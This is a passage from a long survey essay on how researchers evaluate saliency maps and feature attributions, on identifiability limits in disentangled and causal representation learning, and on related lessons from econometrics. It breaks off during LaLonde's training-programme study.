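*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) tested several kinds of saliency map by replacing a trained image classifier with a random one. Some of the maps hardly changed. Researchers can run this null control on an artificial neural network with a few lines of code, but brain imaging has no equivalent because researchers cannot scramble the connections in someone's brain and repeat the scan.

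Until then, researchers had judged the maps mostly by eye. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (Chaszczewicz, 2023) reports that the inventors of the best-known methods had not evaluated any of them quantitatively. Nobody knew the correct map for an image, so a new method looked like progress if its maps were sharper than the previous method's.

### How the maps differ

The simplest saliency map shows each pixel's gradient, which is how sensitive the score for a class, such as "bird", is to that pixel. Gradient maps tend to be speckled, so researchers proposed several ways to clean them up. Gradient × input multiplies each pixel's gradient by the pixel's value. Integrated gradients gradually changes a baseline, usually a black image, into the real image. It averages each pixel's gradient along the way and multiplies the average by the pixel's total change.

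Guided Backpropagation computes the gradient backwards from the output, layer by layer, but sets negative values to zero, which gives sharp images. GradCAM produces a coarser map from the last convolutional layer, where each unit responds to a pattern in one part of the image. It highlights the regions whose responses raised the class score. Guided GradCAM multiplies the two maps to show fine detail inside the highlighted regions.

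### Randomising the weights and the labels

Adebayo and colleagues reasoned that a saliency map meant to explain a trained network should depend on what the network has learned. They made maps for Inception v3, a widely used classifier of everyday photographs, then replaced the weights nearest the output with random numbers and made the maps again. They worked back towards the input in 17 stages until they had randomised every weight, and compared the maps at each stage with the originals. In a second version of the test, they randomised one layer at a time and left the others intact. They repeated the tests on smaller networks that classified handwritten digits or items of clothing.

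The gradient and GradCAM maps changed, so both methods passed. Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM failed because their maps stayed almost the same no matter how many layers were randomised.

In another test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of the training images, so that a picture of a 7 might carry the label 2, and trained a new network of the same design until it got more than 95% of these labels right. It could do this only by memorising them, and on new images it did no better than guessing. Its gradient and GradCAM maps again differed substantially from those of a network trained on the true labels. The Guided Backpropagation map differed somewhat, but it still marked most of the digit as relevant, and someone who saw only that map could easily have thought the network was recognising digits.

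Integrated gradients and gradient × input were harder to judge. The outline of the junco remained visible after several stages of randomisation, but the positive and negative values within it were scrambled. The maps from before and after randomisation were still similar when Adebayo and colleagues ranked the pixels by absolute value, but when they kept the signs, the correlation fell to zero almost as soon as they randomised the top layers.

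A toy network shows how this happens. Its output is a weighted sum of four pixels, so its gradient is its list of weights. The image has two black pixels, with a value of 0, followed by two white ones, with a value of 1.

| Network | Gradient map | Gradient × input map |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | 0.3, −0.8, 0.5, −0.6 | 0, 0, 0.5, −0.6 |
| Random | −0.7, 0.2, −0.4, 0.6 | 0, 0, −0.4, 0.6 |

Both maps in the last column leave the black pixels blank and mark the white ones. If a picture shows only the size of each value, the two networks' maps look nearly identical, because the viewer mostly sees the image itself. The maps differ in sign at the third pixel, which raises the trained network's output and lowers the random one's. Integrated gradients with a black baseline gives exactly the same two maps here.

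In 2018, Mukund Sundararajan and Ankur Taly, two of the inventors of integrated gradients, argued that their method passes the test once the signs are included (recounted in Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022, *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*). This is a fair defence of the method, but it doesn't cover maps displayed without signs, as many of Adebayo and colleagues' pictures were.

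### The comparison with an edge detector

An edge detector marks places in an image where brightness changes sharply. It needs no training and does not use a classifier. Adebayo and colleagues compared its output with the saliency maps and found that some of the maps looked strikingly similar to it, especially those from Guided Backpropagation and its variants.

They traced the resemblance to the design of the networks, using a very simple one that slides a single 3 × 3 filter over the image and adds up the positive responses. The gradient at each pixel then depends only on which of the nine responses around it are positive. That pattern is the same across a patch of plain sky, so the gradient is constant there, but both change at the edge of a wing. Even a random filter therefore produces a map that picks out edges.

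A saliency map that mostly follows edges looks like a convincing explanation because objects have outlines. If a network recognises boats by the water around them, such a map will still outline the boat, and a developer checking for this kind of mistake will conclude that there isn't one.

Adebayo and colleagues concluded only that methods which fail their tests cannot help with tasks that depend on what the network learned, such as debugging. They called the work a step towards more rigorous evaluation "rather than a verdict on existing methods".

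### Was it the method or the images?

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, suggested that the choice of images might have caused some of the failures. A good map of a network trained on handwritten digits should mark the digit, but a random network might also respond mainly to the digit because there is nothing else in the image. The two maps would then match even if the method worked perfectly. Many of the photographs used to train classifiers also have one centred object.

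The task is a confounder because it determines both what the trained network learns and which images the researchers use to compare the maps. Yona and Greenfeld therefore designed tasks where they knew what information the trained network had to use and where they expected a random network to respond differently.

In one task, they deleted the bottom half of some digits and trained a network to tell whole digits from halved ones. On whole digits, its Guided Backpropagation maps differed clearly from a random network's. In another task, they added a rectangle, a circle or nothing to each digit, then trained one network to name the digit and another to name the added shape, if any. Both networks were 99% accurate, and the maps highlighted the digit for the first and the added shape for the second. They also put pairs of photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and trained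 a network to name only the item that belonged to a chosen group of classes. The trained network's maps highlighted the espresso, while a random network's highlighted both pictures.

Guided Backpropagation and the plain gradient passed all of these tests. These results come from example pictures for two methods, but a few clear examples are enough to refute the claim that Guided Backpropagation never responds to what a network has learned. However, its maps barely differ between trained and untrained networks for the kind of photograph people most often use, and Yona and Greenfeld did not show otherwise. Someone who has only a Guided Backpropagation map of an ordinary, centred bird still can't tell whether the network was trained.

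Yona and Greenfeld accepted that a saliency map should depend on the network. But they worried that, once researchers choose the tasks carefully, the test may be so easy to pass that it does not separate good methods from bad ones.

### Noise passes the test

Binder and colleagues found a more basic problem with using the test to rank methods. A method passes if the two maps being compared have low similarity. One measure of similarity, the structural similarity index (SSIM), depends on the maps' covariance, which is how much their values rise and fall together. A method that ignored the network and drew fresh random noise every time would produce maps with a covariance of about zero, so it would get a nearly perfect result. Gradients in deep networks behave partly like noise, which may explain some of the plain gradient's good performance.

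Binder and colleagues also argued that a good saliency map should not change completely when a network is randomised. When researchers randomise a network from the output downwards, the layers near the input stay unchanged until the end. If those layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, later layers can't either, so an accurate map should leave the lake blank both before and after randomisation. Strong signals also tend to survive. For example, a randomised unit might receive input from two groups of units of the same size, one ten times as active as the other. If the more active group's contribution is positive, the less active group has only about a 3% chance of contributing more.

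Randomising a layer can change a network's output very little. ResNet-34, another image classifier, has skip connections, which carry signals past a layer unaltered. When Binder and colleagues randomised one of its layers near the output, the scores for the 1,000 classes stayed strongly correlated with the original ones. A saliency map that changed dramatically would have misrepresented a network that still behaved much as before.

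They also compared the methods by hiding parts of the image. In each of 1,000 photographs, they blurred the 30 regions that a map marked most strongly and measured how far the classifier's confidence fell. Confidence should fall faster when the map is better. Guided Backpropagation clearly beat the gradient, gradient × input and integrated gradients on this test, the reverse of the 2018 result. Several versions of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which divides the output score among the units that contributed to it, also clearly beat those three methods.

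Five of the six authors had helped to invent LRP, which does badly on randomisation tests, so they had an interest in the outcome. Their argument about noise doesn't depend on that interest. They point out that hiding parts of an image is also an imperfect test, because it creates images unlike any the network has seen. They recommend using randomisation only as a yes-or-no test of whether the map responds to the network at all.

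*Classification Metrics for Image Explanations* (Fresz, Loercher and Huber, 2024) similarly holds that, in general, failing a sanity check reveals a problem but passing one isn't enough to justify trust. After the work on tasks and skip connections, even a failure needs checking, to make sure that the network's behaviour changed and that the correct map should have changed with it.

### A proof that some maps cannot answer common questions

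Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024), in *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution*, reached a stronger result without comparing any pictures. Feature attribution methods give each part of an input, such as a pixel or a table entry, a share of the credit for the output. The theorem covers methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if the shares add up to the difference between the model's output and a baseline output. It is linear if, when one model is the sum of two others, its attributions are the sum of the attributions for those two models. Integrated gradients has both properties, and so does SHAP, a popular method that credits each feature with its average effect when features are added to the calculation in different orders.

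People often use such attributions to predict what would happen if a feature changed. A model with a single feature, x, shows what can go wrong. Let the baseline be x = 0 and the actual input be x = 1, and compare two models:

f(x) = x

g(x) = 4x − 3x²

The functions f and g both give 0 at the baseline and 1 at the input. Because there is only one feature, completeness requires its attribution to be 1 in both cases. But if x rises to 1.1, f rises to 1.1 and g falls to 0.77. Someone who knows only the attribution cannot tell whether a small increase in x will raise or lower the output.

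Bilodeau and colleagues proved that this problem extends to models with many features, provided the range of possible models is moderately rich, as it is for neural networks. Complete and linear methods can then do no better than random guessing at inferring how a model behaves near a given input. In experiments on real data, SHAP and integrated gradients sometimes performed close to the level of random guessing.

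This is an identifiability critique in the strict sense. The models f and g belong to the same equivalence class because their attributions are identical, so calculating the attribution more precisely wouldn't distinguish them. Randomising the weights wouldn't reveal the problem either, since a random model would usually have a different output at x = 1 and so a different attribution. Integrated gradients can therefore pass the 2018 test, with signs included, without answering the user's question.

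The theorem shows only that these methods can fail. If the user can justify assuming that the model is nearly linear between the baseline and the input, an attribution of 1 does imply that the output is rising. The theorem doesn't cover the plain gradient, because the gradient isn't complete. Here the gradient gives the right answer for small changes, with slopes of 1 and −2. Anyone who wants to know what happens at x = 1.1 can also run the model there directly. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend this approach, and found that once researchers state exactly what they want to know, querying the model repeatedly can work better than more elaborate attribution methods.

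Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) later proved in *The Attribution Impossibility*, with 305 computer-checked theorems, that no ranking of features that carry the same information can be faithful, stable and complete at once. If a lending model receives each applicant's income in two identical columns, one training run might rely on the first column and another on the second, and the two models would make identical decisions. Which column ranks as more important would then depend on chance. Caraker and colleagues recommend averaging the attributions over many trained models, which in this example would give the two columns about equal importance.

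### More scores, and little agreement between them

After 2018, randomisation tests became a standard part of evaluating saliency maps. Quantus, a software toolkit from 2023, includes them as one of its six categories of test, and researchers later ran similar random-weight controls on other interpretability methods. But more than one method can pass these tests, so researchers turned to numerical scores to choose among those that did.

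Most of these scores measure faithfulness, or how well a map reflects what the network does. For the most common kind, researchers remove the pixels that the map marks most strongly and measure how much the network's confidence falls, as Binder and colleagues did. Suppose blanking out the top tenth of the pixels lowers the network's confidence in "husky" from 0.9 to 0.3, while blanking out a random tenth lowers it to 0.7. The map seems to have found something important, but part of the fall might be due to the network not being used to images with holes. In 2019, Sara Hooker and colleagues addressed this by removing the marked pixels from the training images and retraining the network. However, the retrained network isn't the one the map was supposed to explain.

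Other researchers built images for which they knew roughly where the evidence was. Fresz and colleagues arranged four photographs in a grid, for example two tabby cats and two sports cars, and scored each saliency map for "tabby" by the share of its positive values that fell on the cats. A map with 80% of them there scored 0.8. This assumes that evidence for a tabby appears mainly in pictures of tabbies. Researchers can locate the evidence more exactly in artificial images, but Chaszczewicz warns that a method that does well on them may not do well on the images a user cares about.

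In *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI* (2024), Klein, Lüth and colleagues tested whether the many available scores agree. They calculated 20 scores for 17 explanation methods on ordinary photographs, medical scans, satellite images and three-dimensional data, in 7,560 combinations. Eleven of the scores were meant to measure faithfulness. They checked whether each method's rank varied less from score to score than random ranks would.

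On images, the faithfulness scores passed this test in only 44% of cases. They never passed for maps made by covering parts of the image in turn, and always passed for expected gradients, a method that averages integrated gradients over many baselines. Expected gradients also ranked first overall, though none of the 18 earlier comparisons Klein and colleagues reviewed had included it. With only eleven scores, failing the test doesn't prove that the ranks were random. Even so, a researcher who reports one or two scores could often reach a different verdict by picking others. The earlier comparisons had done roughly that, and had contradicted one another about GradCAM. The three scores for how simple a map is always agreed, but they don't measure whether the map is correct.

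Randomisation is not among the 20 scores, which is consistent with the advice to use it only as a pass-or-fail check.

Agreement is limited evidence that a score measures faithfulness. Fresz and colleagues borrow psychologists' distinction between reliability (consistent results) and validity (measuring the intended thing). They treat each image as a rater that ranks the saliency methods by score, then calculate how far the raters agree. If the ranking changes from image to image, the score is a poor guide to which method to use next. Even if the ranking stays the same, the score might be consistently measuring something other than faithfulness. Like psychologists with mental tests, explainability researchers had to validate a measure of something they could not observe.

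The same sequence occurred in research on text. Many language-processing networks have attention weights, which determine how strongly each word influences a calculation, and researchers began to read large weights as explanations. In 2019 Sarthak Jain and Byron Wallace tested this by changing the weights. When asked where Sandra was, one network put most of its attention on the correct word, "garden", but it gave almost the same answer when they shifted the attention to an irrelevant word. Later that year Sarah Wiegreffe and Yuval Pinter objected that altering the weights for one sentence at a time was too easy. When they trained whole networks to find alternative weights, the alternatives differed less from the originals. Other teams then got different results on different tasks. Chaszczewicz sees the same three stages in the research on saliency maps and on attention: an appealing method,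 a critical experiment, and evaluations that contradict one another.

User studies can test whether an explanation helps people do a task, but their value depends on what researchers ask the participants. Fresz and colleagues caution that users tend to overestimate how well they understand a model. Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying VXAI*, add that people cannot reliably tell whether an odd map comes from a faulty explanation or a faulty network. If participants only rate how convincing a map looks, the edge detector may do well again. A better study measures whether they find more of a network's errors with the map than without it, but this costs more and takes longer.

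### What researchers publish and what practitioners use

In *Position*, Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) surveyed the content of recent explainability papers. They used a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to answer 20 yes-or-no questions about 617 papers, mostly from 2023 and 2024, at the three main machine learning conferences. They also tried the questions on much smaller samples from CVPR, a computer vision conference, and ACL, a language processing conference.

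| What the paper claims | NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR | CVPR 2025 | ACL 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its main contribution is a new method | 77% | 77% | 66% |
| It formally defines explainability or interpretability | 11% | 0% | 4% |
| It tests the faithfulness of explanations | 56% | 62% | 55% |
| It includes a user study | 11% | 19% | 20% |
| It is mainly about attribution or saliency maps | 18% | 23% | 9% |
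| It is mainly about concepts, including sparse autoencoders | 31% | 42% | 25% |
| It is mainly about mechanistic interpretability | 19% | 8% | 27% |

Nobody made the same count before 2018, so the table cannot show how much the critiques changed. The nearest comparison is Nauta and colleagues' review of work up to 2020, which, according to Moshkovitz and colleagues, found that one in three papers relied on anecdotal examples alone. By that standard, practice has improved, since more than half of papers report a faithfulness test, but the improvement is modest given how the scores disagree.

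Explainability research has clearly shifted towards concepts and internal mechanisms, which now face similar critiques. It is doubtful whether the saliency critiques caused this shift. Attribution is more than twice as common in the vision sample as in the language sample, so some of the shift may have happened because researchers moved from image classifiers to language models.

These percentages are rough. The language model recorded what papers claimed and did not assess the quality of their tests. Moshkovitz and colleagues checked only 25 of its answers by hand and agreed with 22, so the true rate of agreement could plausibly be anywhere from 70% to 96%. If the model wrongly answered "yes" even 5% of the time, nearly half of the 11% of papers counted as having user studies might not have one. About half of the papers it screened also concerned models designed to be interpretable, whereas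 the position paper mainly criticises explanations added after training. The 77% for new methods would still be a majority at any plausible error rate.

Moshkovitz and colleagues also surveyed 34 people who had used these explanation methods in a recent project. Attribution was still the most popular kind, used by 70.6%, and the 24 people who used it named 16 different techniques. Only 29.4% said they had chosen a method because rigorous research supported it, while 52.9% cited ease of use or good documentation and 47.1% cited popularity. Asked how they had checked that the explanations were correct, 38.2% mentioned sanity checks, though in the survey that term covered checks suited to their own subject and not necessarily the 2018 tests. Almost a quarter had not checked at all, and 44.1% said they hadn't known how to check.

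Yet 76.5% said the explanations had helped moderately or significantly. A survey cannot show whether these respondents found something useful that the scores miss or were looking at explanations that revealed no more about the model than an edge detector would. Only 34 people responded, 70.6% of them from universities, and people who liked the methods may have been more willing to answer. Even if the sample were random, the 95% confidence interval for the 29.4% who cited rigorous research would run from about 17% to 46%.

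### Evaluation in 2026

The 2018 experiments exposed a difficulty in evaluating explanations that persists today, although the image classifiers they used are now old and most of the methods they tested have newer competitors. Dembinsky and colleagues collected 362 publications that propose or use automatic scores for explanations, and sorted the scores into 41 groups. They report that the field still has no standard way to evaluate explanations and no consensus on which scores to use.

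One reason may be that a saliency map can answer several questions, and researchers seldom say which one they mean. *Rethinking Saliency Maps* (Elisha, Cohen et al., 2026) gives the example of a picture of a husky. A map explaining why a network chose "husky" might mark the whole dog. A map explaining why it chose "husky" and not "shih-tzu" should mark only what distinguishes the two breeds, and explaining why it chose "dog" might require a third map. Most scores test only the first kind of explanation. Elisha and colleagues say that researchers still don't agree on what saliency maps are for, and they propose four additional scores.

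Moshkovitz and colleagues want researchers to settle such questions before inventing more methods. Their checklist asks whether a paper defines its goal precisely, makes claims that an experiment could refute, tests faithfulness in a way that suits the goal, names a real use, and evaluates the explanation with people in that setting. They cite the 2018 sanity checks as good examples of experiments that could have refuted a claim. They exempt research on model internals that aims mainly at scientific understanding.

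They also include three arguments against their position. One is that existing methods may be so flawed that building theory around them would be a waste, and researchers should drop them and explore instead. They answer that they want clear goals and tests, which would also apply to future methods, rather than theorems about current ones. Another is that quick, informal methods give practitioners something useful now, while theory could take years. They reply that shared principles would save more effort in the long run, which is plausible but hard to check.

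The objection with the most historical support is that deep learning itself advanced through trial and error, well ahead of any theory. Moshkovitz and colleagues answer that deep learning researchers could see whether a new method predicted better, while explainability researchers have no such signal. The conflicting faithfulness scores support them on this point. But the comparison also suggests a remedy that doesn't require an agreed definition of explanation. Researchers can choose a task with a known answer, such as finding a fault deliberately planted in a network, and compare how often people find it using each method with how often they find it just by querying the network.

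## How did research on disentangled representations respond to a proof of impossibility?

Researchers who study disentangled representations have an advantage over those who study saliency maps, because they can build data sets for which they know the right answer. A disentangled representation is a list of numbers, each of which tracks one real factor in the data. For pictures of simple objects, one number might track size, another colour and another viewing angle. Many researchers hoped that networks could learn such lists from unlabelled pictures alone. *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2019) proved that this is impossible without further assumptions. Researchers have since proved that several kinds of extra evidence are enough, but they have rarely tested these guarantees on real data, and the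 results so far are poor.

### Why unlabelled pictures cannot decide

Most of the methods were versions of the variational autoencoder (VAE), in which an encoder network compresses each picture into a short list of numbers and a decoder network rebuilds the picture from them. Training also pushes the numbers to be independent of one another, in the hope that each will represent a different factor.

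Suppose each picture shows a disc whose size and brightness vary independently. A disentangled representation could record each disc's percentile for size and for brightness. A rival representation could convert these two percentiles into the matching values of a normal distribution, *a* and *b*, calculate (a + b)/√2 and (a − b)/√2, and convert the results back into percentiles.

A disc at the 84th percentile for size and the 50th for brightness gets the rival numbers 76 and 76. A disc of the same size but at the 84th percentile for brightness gets 92 and 50. Changing only the brightness therefore changes both rival numbers. Yet across all the pictures, the rival numbers are independent and evenly spread between 0 and 100, like the original percentiles. A decoder that reverses the calculation before drawing the disc will produce the same pictures in the same proportions.

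Locatello and colleagues proved that infinitely many such rivals exist whenever there are two or more independent factors, including rivals in which every factor affects every number almost everywhere. The middle step of the example is the rotation problem from factor analysis. In factor analysis, the right axes could be identified if the factors were not normally distributed. That solution fails here because a nonlinear model can make the factors normal before it rotates them.

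Aapo Hyvärinen and Petteri Pajunen had published a similar result in 1999 for nonlinear independent component analysis, where the mixtures are not weighted sums. Locatello and colleagues called their own theorem perhaps unsurprising. They said it did not rule out success in practice, since real data might have structure that suits a method's inductive biases (the preferences built into its design).

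### An experiment with 12,000 models

Locatello and colleagues trained more than 12,000 models to see how the methods performed in practice. They ran six methods on seven data sets, with six settings for each method and 50 random seeds for each setting. The seed determines chance details of training, such as a network's initial weights.

On average, the choice of method explained only 37% of the variance in disentanglement scores. Method and hyperparameter settings together explained 59%, and the rest came from the random seed. The seed had such a large effect that a run with bad settings often scored higher than one with good settings.

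Researchers could not get around this by training 50 networks and keeping the best, because calculating the disentanglement scores required the true factors. Measures that needed no labels, such as how accurately a network rebuilt its input, did not reliably identify the good models. Choosing settings on one labelled data set and using them on another also helped little. Judged by the same score on the new data, a model with the chosen settings matched or beat a randomly selected model in only 59% of trials.

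Supporters of disentanglement had also expected it to reduce the number of labelled examples needed for later tasks. Higher disentanglement scores did not reliably reduce that number, although Locatello and colleagues warned that their models might not have been disentangled well enough for a fair test. They recommended that researchers state their inductive biases and any supervision, demonstrate practical benefits, and test on varied data sets.

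### Evidence that breaks the tie

Pairs of pictures are one way to exclude the rival representation. If two discs have the same size but different brightness, only one number differs between them in the correct representation, while both differ in the rival. A method that looks for representations in which few numbers change between paired pictures can therefore reject the rival. *Weakly-Supervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* (Locatello, Poole and colleagues, 2020) proved that this can work even if nobody knows which factors each pair shares. Neighbouring video frames of a robot arm could supply such pairs, since only some joints will have moved.

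The 2020 paper's proof assumes that the factors are independent and continuous, that each picture corresponds to exactly one set of factor values, and that the number of changed factors is fixed and known. The set of shared factors must also vary enough from pair to pair to separate every factor from the rest, because two factors that always changed together could not be told apart. The paper acknowledges that real data may not meet these assumptions, but reports reliable results from more than 15,000 models on five data sets, one of which contains real images of a robot.

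In nonlinear independent component analysis, researchers often use an auxiliary variable, such as the time of each observation or a class label. They usually assume that the factors are independent once this variable is known, and that their distributions change enough as it changes. Suppose that in pictures taken in the evening, the standard deviation of *b* (the discs' brightness) is half that of *a* (their size). Size and brightness are still independent among these pictures, but (a + b)/√2 and (a − b)/√2 now have a correlation of 0.6, so the rival can be ruled out. *Towards efficient representation identification in supervised learning* (2022) shows that auxiliary information can largely separate the factors in some models even without this conditional independence.

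Causal representation learning drops the assumption that the factors are independent and tries to recover factors that may cause one another. Many of its methods use data from several environments, each with an intervention on a factor. One method, published by Simon Buchholz and colleagues in 2023, requires an intervention on every factor in turn and assumes that the factors influence one another linearly with normally distributed noise. Other methods use several sensors that respond to some of the same factors, or a time series with a record of which factor was intervened on at each step.

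Such proofs are easy to get wrong. In 2021 Yixin Wang and Michael Jordan claimed that factors are identifiable if every combination of their values can occur. *On Pitfalls of Identifiability in Unsupervised Learning* (Ghosh, Gresele and colleagues, 2022) gave a counterexample with two factors spread evenly over a square. Twisting a disc inside the square, with more rotation nearer the centre, mixes the factors but leaves the points evenly spread. Wang and Jordan then added an assumption, but Ghosh and colleagues found it unclear what the assumption would mean for real data.

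According to the 2020 paper on pairs, the field's focus shifted back to partly supervised methods after the impossibility theorem. But the theorem can't explain the whole shift, because in 2016 Hyvärinen and Hiroshi Morioka had already used changes over time to recover factors. Their field had known about the problem since 1999.

### A test with real light

Researchers usually test a new method on artificial data that satisfy its assumptions. In *Sanity Checking Causal Representation Learning on a Simple Real-World System*, Gamella, Bing and Runge (2025) instead tested methods on a physical system, a tunnel containing a coloured light, two rotating polarising filters, a camera and several sensors. They controlled all five factors (the brightness of the red, green and blue lights and the angles of the two filters), so they knew the right answer. They also chose the factors' values to suit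 each method's assumptions, so only the step from factors to measurements was outside their control.

They tested one method from each of three families and also ran each on simulated measurements from the same tunnel. The method of Buchholz and colleagues did well on the simulation, with an average correlation of 0.89 between the true factors and the learned numbers. On the real images the correlation was only 0.29, and the method inferred very different causal relations each time they restarted it. The most likely reason is noise in the real images, since the method assumes that the same factors always produce the same picture.

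The method for several sensors recovered the light's colour but not the filter angles, even when one sensor measured an angle almost perfectly. The time-series method failed on both real and simulated data. An ordinary network trained with labels recovered all five factors, so the images did contain the missing information.

A failure in such a simple system is a bad sign for more complicated ones. But Gamella and colleagues tested only one method per family, and could not rule out that a different network design or more data would have helped two of the three methods. They think the field has responded to its lack of real applications mostly by proving theorems under weaker assumptions, and has neglected the engineering needed to make methods work.

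*CausalVerse* (2025) also found a substantial gap, using realistic simulations that did not always meet the methods' assumptions. The numbers learned by one method could together be used to predict about 97% of the variation in the factors, but individual numbers had an average correlation of only 0.43 with individual factors, because information about different factors was still mixed together. This does not contradict the method's theory, which guarantees only that groups of factors can be recovered.

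Some reported successes may also be less convincing than they look. In *Who Guards the Guardians?*, Joshi, Saulus and colleagues (2026) found that 25 of 62 recent papers used the average correlation as a score. When the true factors are strongly correlated, a representation that mixes them can score as high as 0.97. The score also rises by chance when there are many learned numbers and few samples, because it uses the best match for each factor, much as brain imaging researchers picked the best voxels. Joshi and colleagues report a score of 0.83 for pure noise in one setting, though their own approximation suggests that the problem is usually milder, with a score of about 0.24 for 4,096 learned numbers and 300 samples. They recommend calculating the same score for a random representation as a null control.

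### Are the built-in preferences enough?

VAEs often did separate the factors in standard data sets, which suggests that their inductive biases might be enough in practice. This success needed explaining, because *Disentangling Disentanglement in Variational Autoencoders* (Mathieu, Rainforth and colleagues, 2018) had shown that rotating the learned numbers need not change the quantity that the β-VAE, a common type of VAE, optimises.

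*Demystifying Inductive Biases for β-VAE Based Architectures* (Zietlow, Rolínek and Martius, 2021) traces the success to a computational shortcut in VAEs, which add noise to each number separately during training. This encourages the numbers to line up with the main directions in which similar pictures differ. In the standard data sets, these directions happen to match the factors the designers chose.

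To test this, Zietlow and colleagues changed every picture slightly, in a way that favoured a mixed representation but preserved all the factors. The table gives scores on Shapes3D, a set of computer-generated scenes. A score of 0 means that, for each factor, the two most informative numbers are equally informative, and a higher score means that one is more informative than the other.

| Method | Original pictures | Targeted changes | Random noise of similar size |
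|---|---|---|---|
| β-VAE | 0.60 | 0.09 | 0.66 |
| Slow-VAE | 0.53 | 0.13 | 0.60 |
| Permutation contrastive learning | 0.44 | 0.47 | 0.40 |

The targeted changes ruined the β-VAE's representation, while random noise did no harm. Slow-VAE also failed, even though it uses changes over time and has a proof of identifiability. In practice, it had apparently relied on the same coincidence as the β-VAE. Permutation contrastive learning, which also uses time but isn't a VAE, was unaffected. Zietlow and colleagues leave open whether real data have the convenient structure of the standard data sets.

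In *Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises*, Simon, Frossard and De Vleeschouwer (2026) turn this coincidence into an assumption. They prove that factors are identifiable without labels if every combination of values can occur, each factor changes the picture in its own direction, and the factors' interactions meet a technical condition. "Its own direction" means that multiplying the effects of small changes in two factors pixel by pixel and adding up the results gives zero. This excludes the twisted disc that refuted Wang and Jordan's claim. When Simon and colleagues removed the β-VAE's bias towards such directions, one of its disentanglement scores on Shapes3D fell from 0.53 to 0.18.

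They present their theorem as a challenge to the impossibility claim, but the two are compatible. Locatello and colleagues had said that suitable assumptions about the data could make the task possible. The theorem's relevance depends on how often real factors meet its assumptions. In the light tunnel, turning either filter mainly brightens or dims the whole picture, depending on the angle between the two. The filters' effects are therefore almost exact opposites, which is far from what the theorem requires. Simon and colleagues tested the theorem on artificial data that met its assumptions, and say that VAEs tend to fail on more complex data.

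Other researchers have deliberately built their preferences into their models. Hsu, Hamid and colleagues (2024), in *Tripod*, combined three such preferences and got the best results to date on four sets of test images. Supervision may still matter more than model design. In models of atoms and molecules, *Information Routing in Atomistic Foundation Models* (2026) found that the training task did more to separate geometry from chemical composition than the symmetries built into the network.

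### What the applications gained

The 2020 study of paired pictures reported benefits for fairness, abstract reasoning and performance on unfamiliar data, but only on benchmark tasks. In *The Third Pillar of Causal Analysis?*, Yao, Huang and colleagues (2025) list possible scientific uses of causal representation learning in climate physics, ecology, psychometrics and biomedicine. They also say that researchers still don't understand well what makes a learned representation useful for causal questions.

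Identifying a factor may not be enough to estimate an effect on it. Most of the guarantees allow a method to stretch or squeeze the scale of each factor. Suppose two untreated ants groom for 1 and 3 minutes and two treated ants groom for 2 minutes each. Both groups average 2 minutes, so the treatment has no average effect. If a method learns the square of grooming time, the averages become 5 and 4, and the treatment seems to reduce grooming. *What is causal about causal models and representations?* (2025) also gives an example of an identified causal model that describes the effects of interventions incorrectly.

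Yao and colleagues tested 2,400 models on real videos in which some ants had been randomly exposed to a treatment. The models had to recognise grooming so that researchers could estimate how the treatment affected it. Yao and colleagues checked whether each model's output still depended on the treatment once the ants' true behaviour was known. Among models with more than 80% accuracy, those that failed this check gave more biased estimates of the effect, a problem that accuracy alone would not have revealed. But people had labelled grooming in some of the videos, whereas the field had originally hoped that models would learn to recognise such behaviour without labels.

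## Which fields changed most, and what did they adopt?

Economics and genetics made broader changes than the fields described so far. Economists who claim that one thing causes another now often name the lottery, rule or event that lets them identify the effect. Geneticists studying common diseases have largely stopped picking a likely gene and testing it in a few hundred people. In both fields, researchers had checked the old methods against better evidence and found that they failed. Researchers still rarely test work on disentangled representations this way.

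### Leamer's complaint

Economists can seldom run experiments on wages or crime, so for decades they relied mainly on regression, fitting equations that predicted an outcome from a suspected cause and other variables that might matter. Leamer (1983), in *Let's Take the Con out of Econometrics*, complained that researchers fitted many such equations, perhaps thousands, and published the ones they liked. Readers therefore couldn't rely on the usual measures of uncertainty, which assume that the researcher chose the equation before seeing the data.

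This part of the complaint resembles the charge of circular analysis in brain imaging, but Leamer also raised a problem of identifiability. Suppose one farmer notices that crops grow better under trees where birds roost and credits the droppings, while another credits the shade. If every shaded plot also gets droppings, both explanations fit the harvests. In general, leaving out a relevant variable can bias an estimate, and researchers cannot tell from the data how large the bias is.

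Leamer divided uncertainty into sampling error, which shrinks as data accumulate, and misspecification error, which does not. If a roomful of volunteers measures a coin with rulers and the average is too rough, adding three more rooms of volunteers will halve the standard error, but buying a micrometer would make more sense.

Leamer's main example was capital punishment. A regression of murder rates in 44 US states in 1950 implied that each execution prevented about 13 murders, with a standard error of 7. Leamer then calculated how much this estimate could change depending on which variables researchers thought belonged in the equation.

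| Variables the researcher insists on including | Murders prevented per execution |
|---|---|
| Punishment | 0.9 to 22.6 |
| Punishment and economic conditions | 10.2 to 15.9 |
| Only the probability of execution | −1.9 to 28.7 |
| Economic conditions | −12.4 to 25.6 |
| Economic and social conditions | −4.1 to 17.3 |

In Leamer's analysis of data on executions and murders, someone who thinks murderers weigh the consequences would conclude that executions deter murder, while someone who blames poverty could find an equation in which each execution led to 12 more murders. Leamer judged any conclusion from these data too fragile to believe.

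Leamer wanted economists to report such ranges routinely. A reader of the table learns that the evidence is weak, but still doesn't know whether executions deter murder.

### LaLonde's test against an experiment

In *Evaluating the Econometric Evaluations of Training Programs with Experimental Data*, LaLonde (1986) followed Leamer's advice to try many specifications, but could also compare their estimates with an experimental result. In the mid-1970s, the National Supported Work Demonstration, an American programme, gave temporary jobs to women on welfare, former drug addicts, former offenders and people who had left school early. The organisers chose participants at random from qualified applicants, so the difference in later earnings between participants and the other qualified applicants was a fair estimate of the programme's effect. That difference was $851 a year for the women and $886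 for the men, in 1982 dollars.

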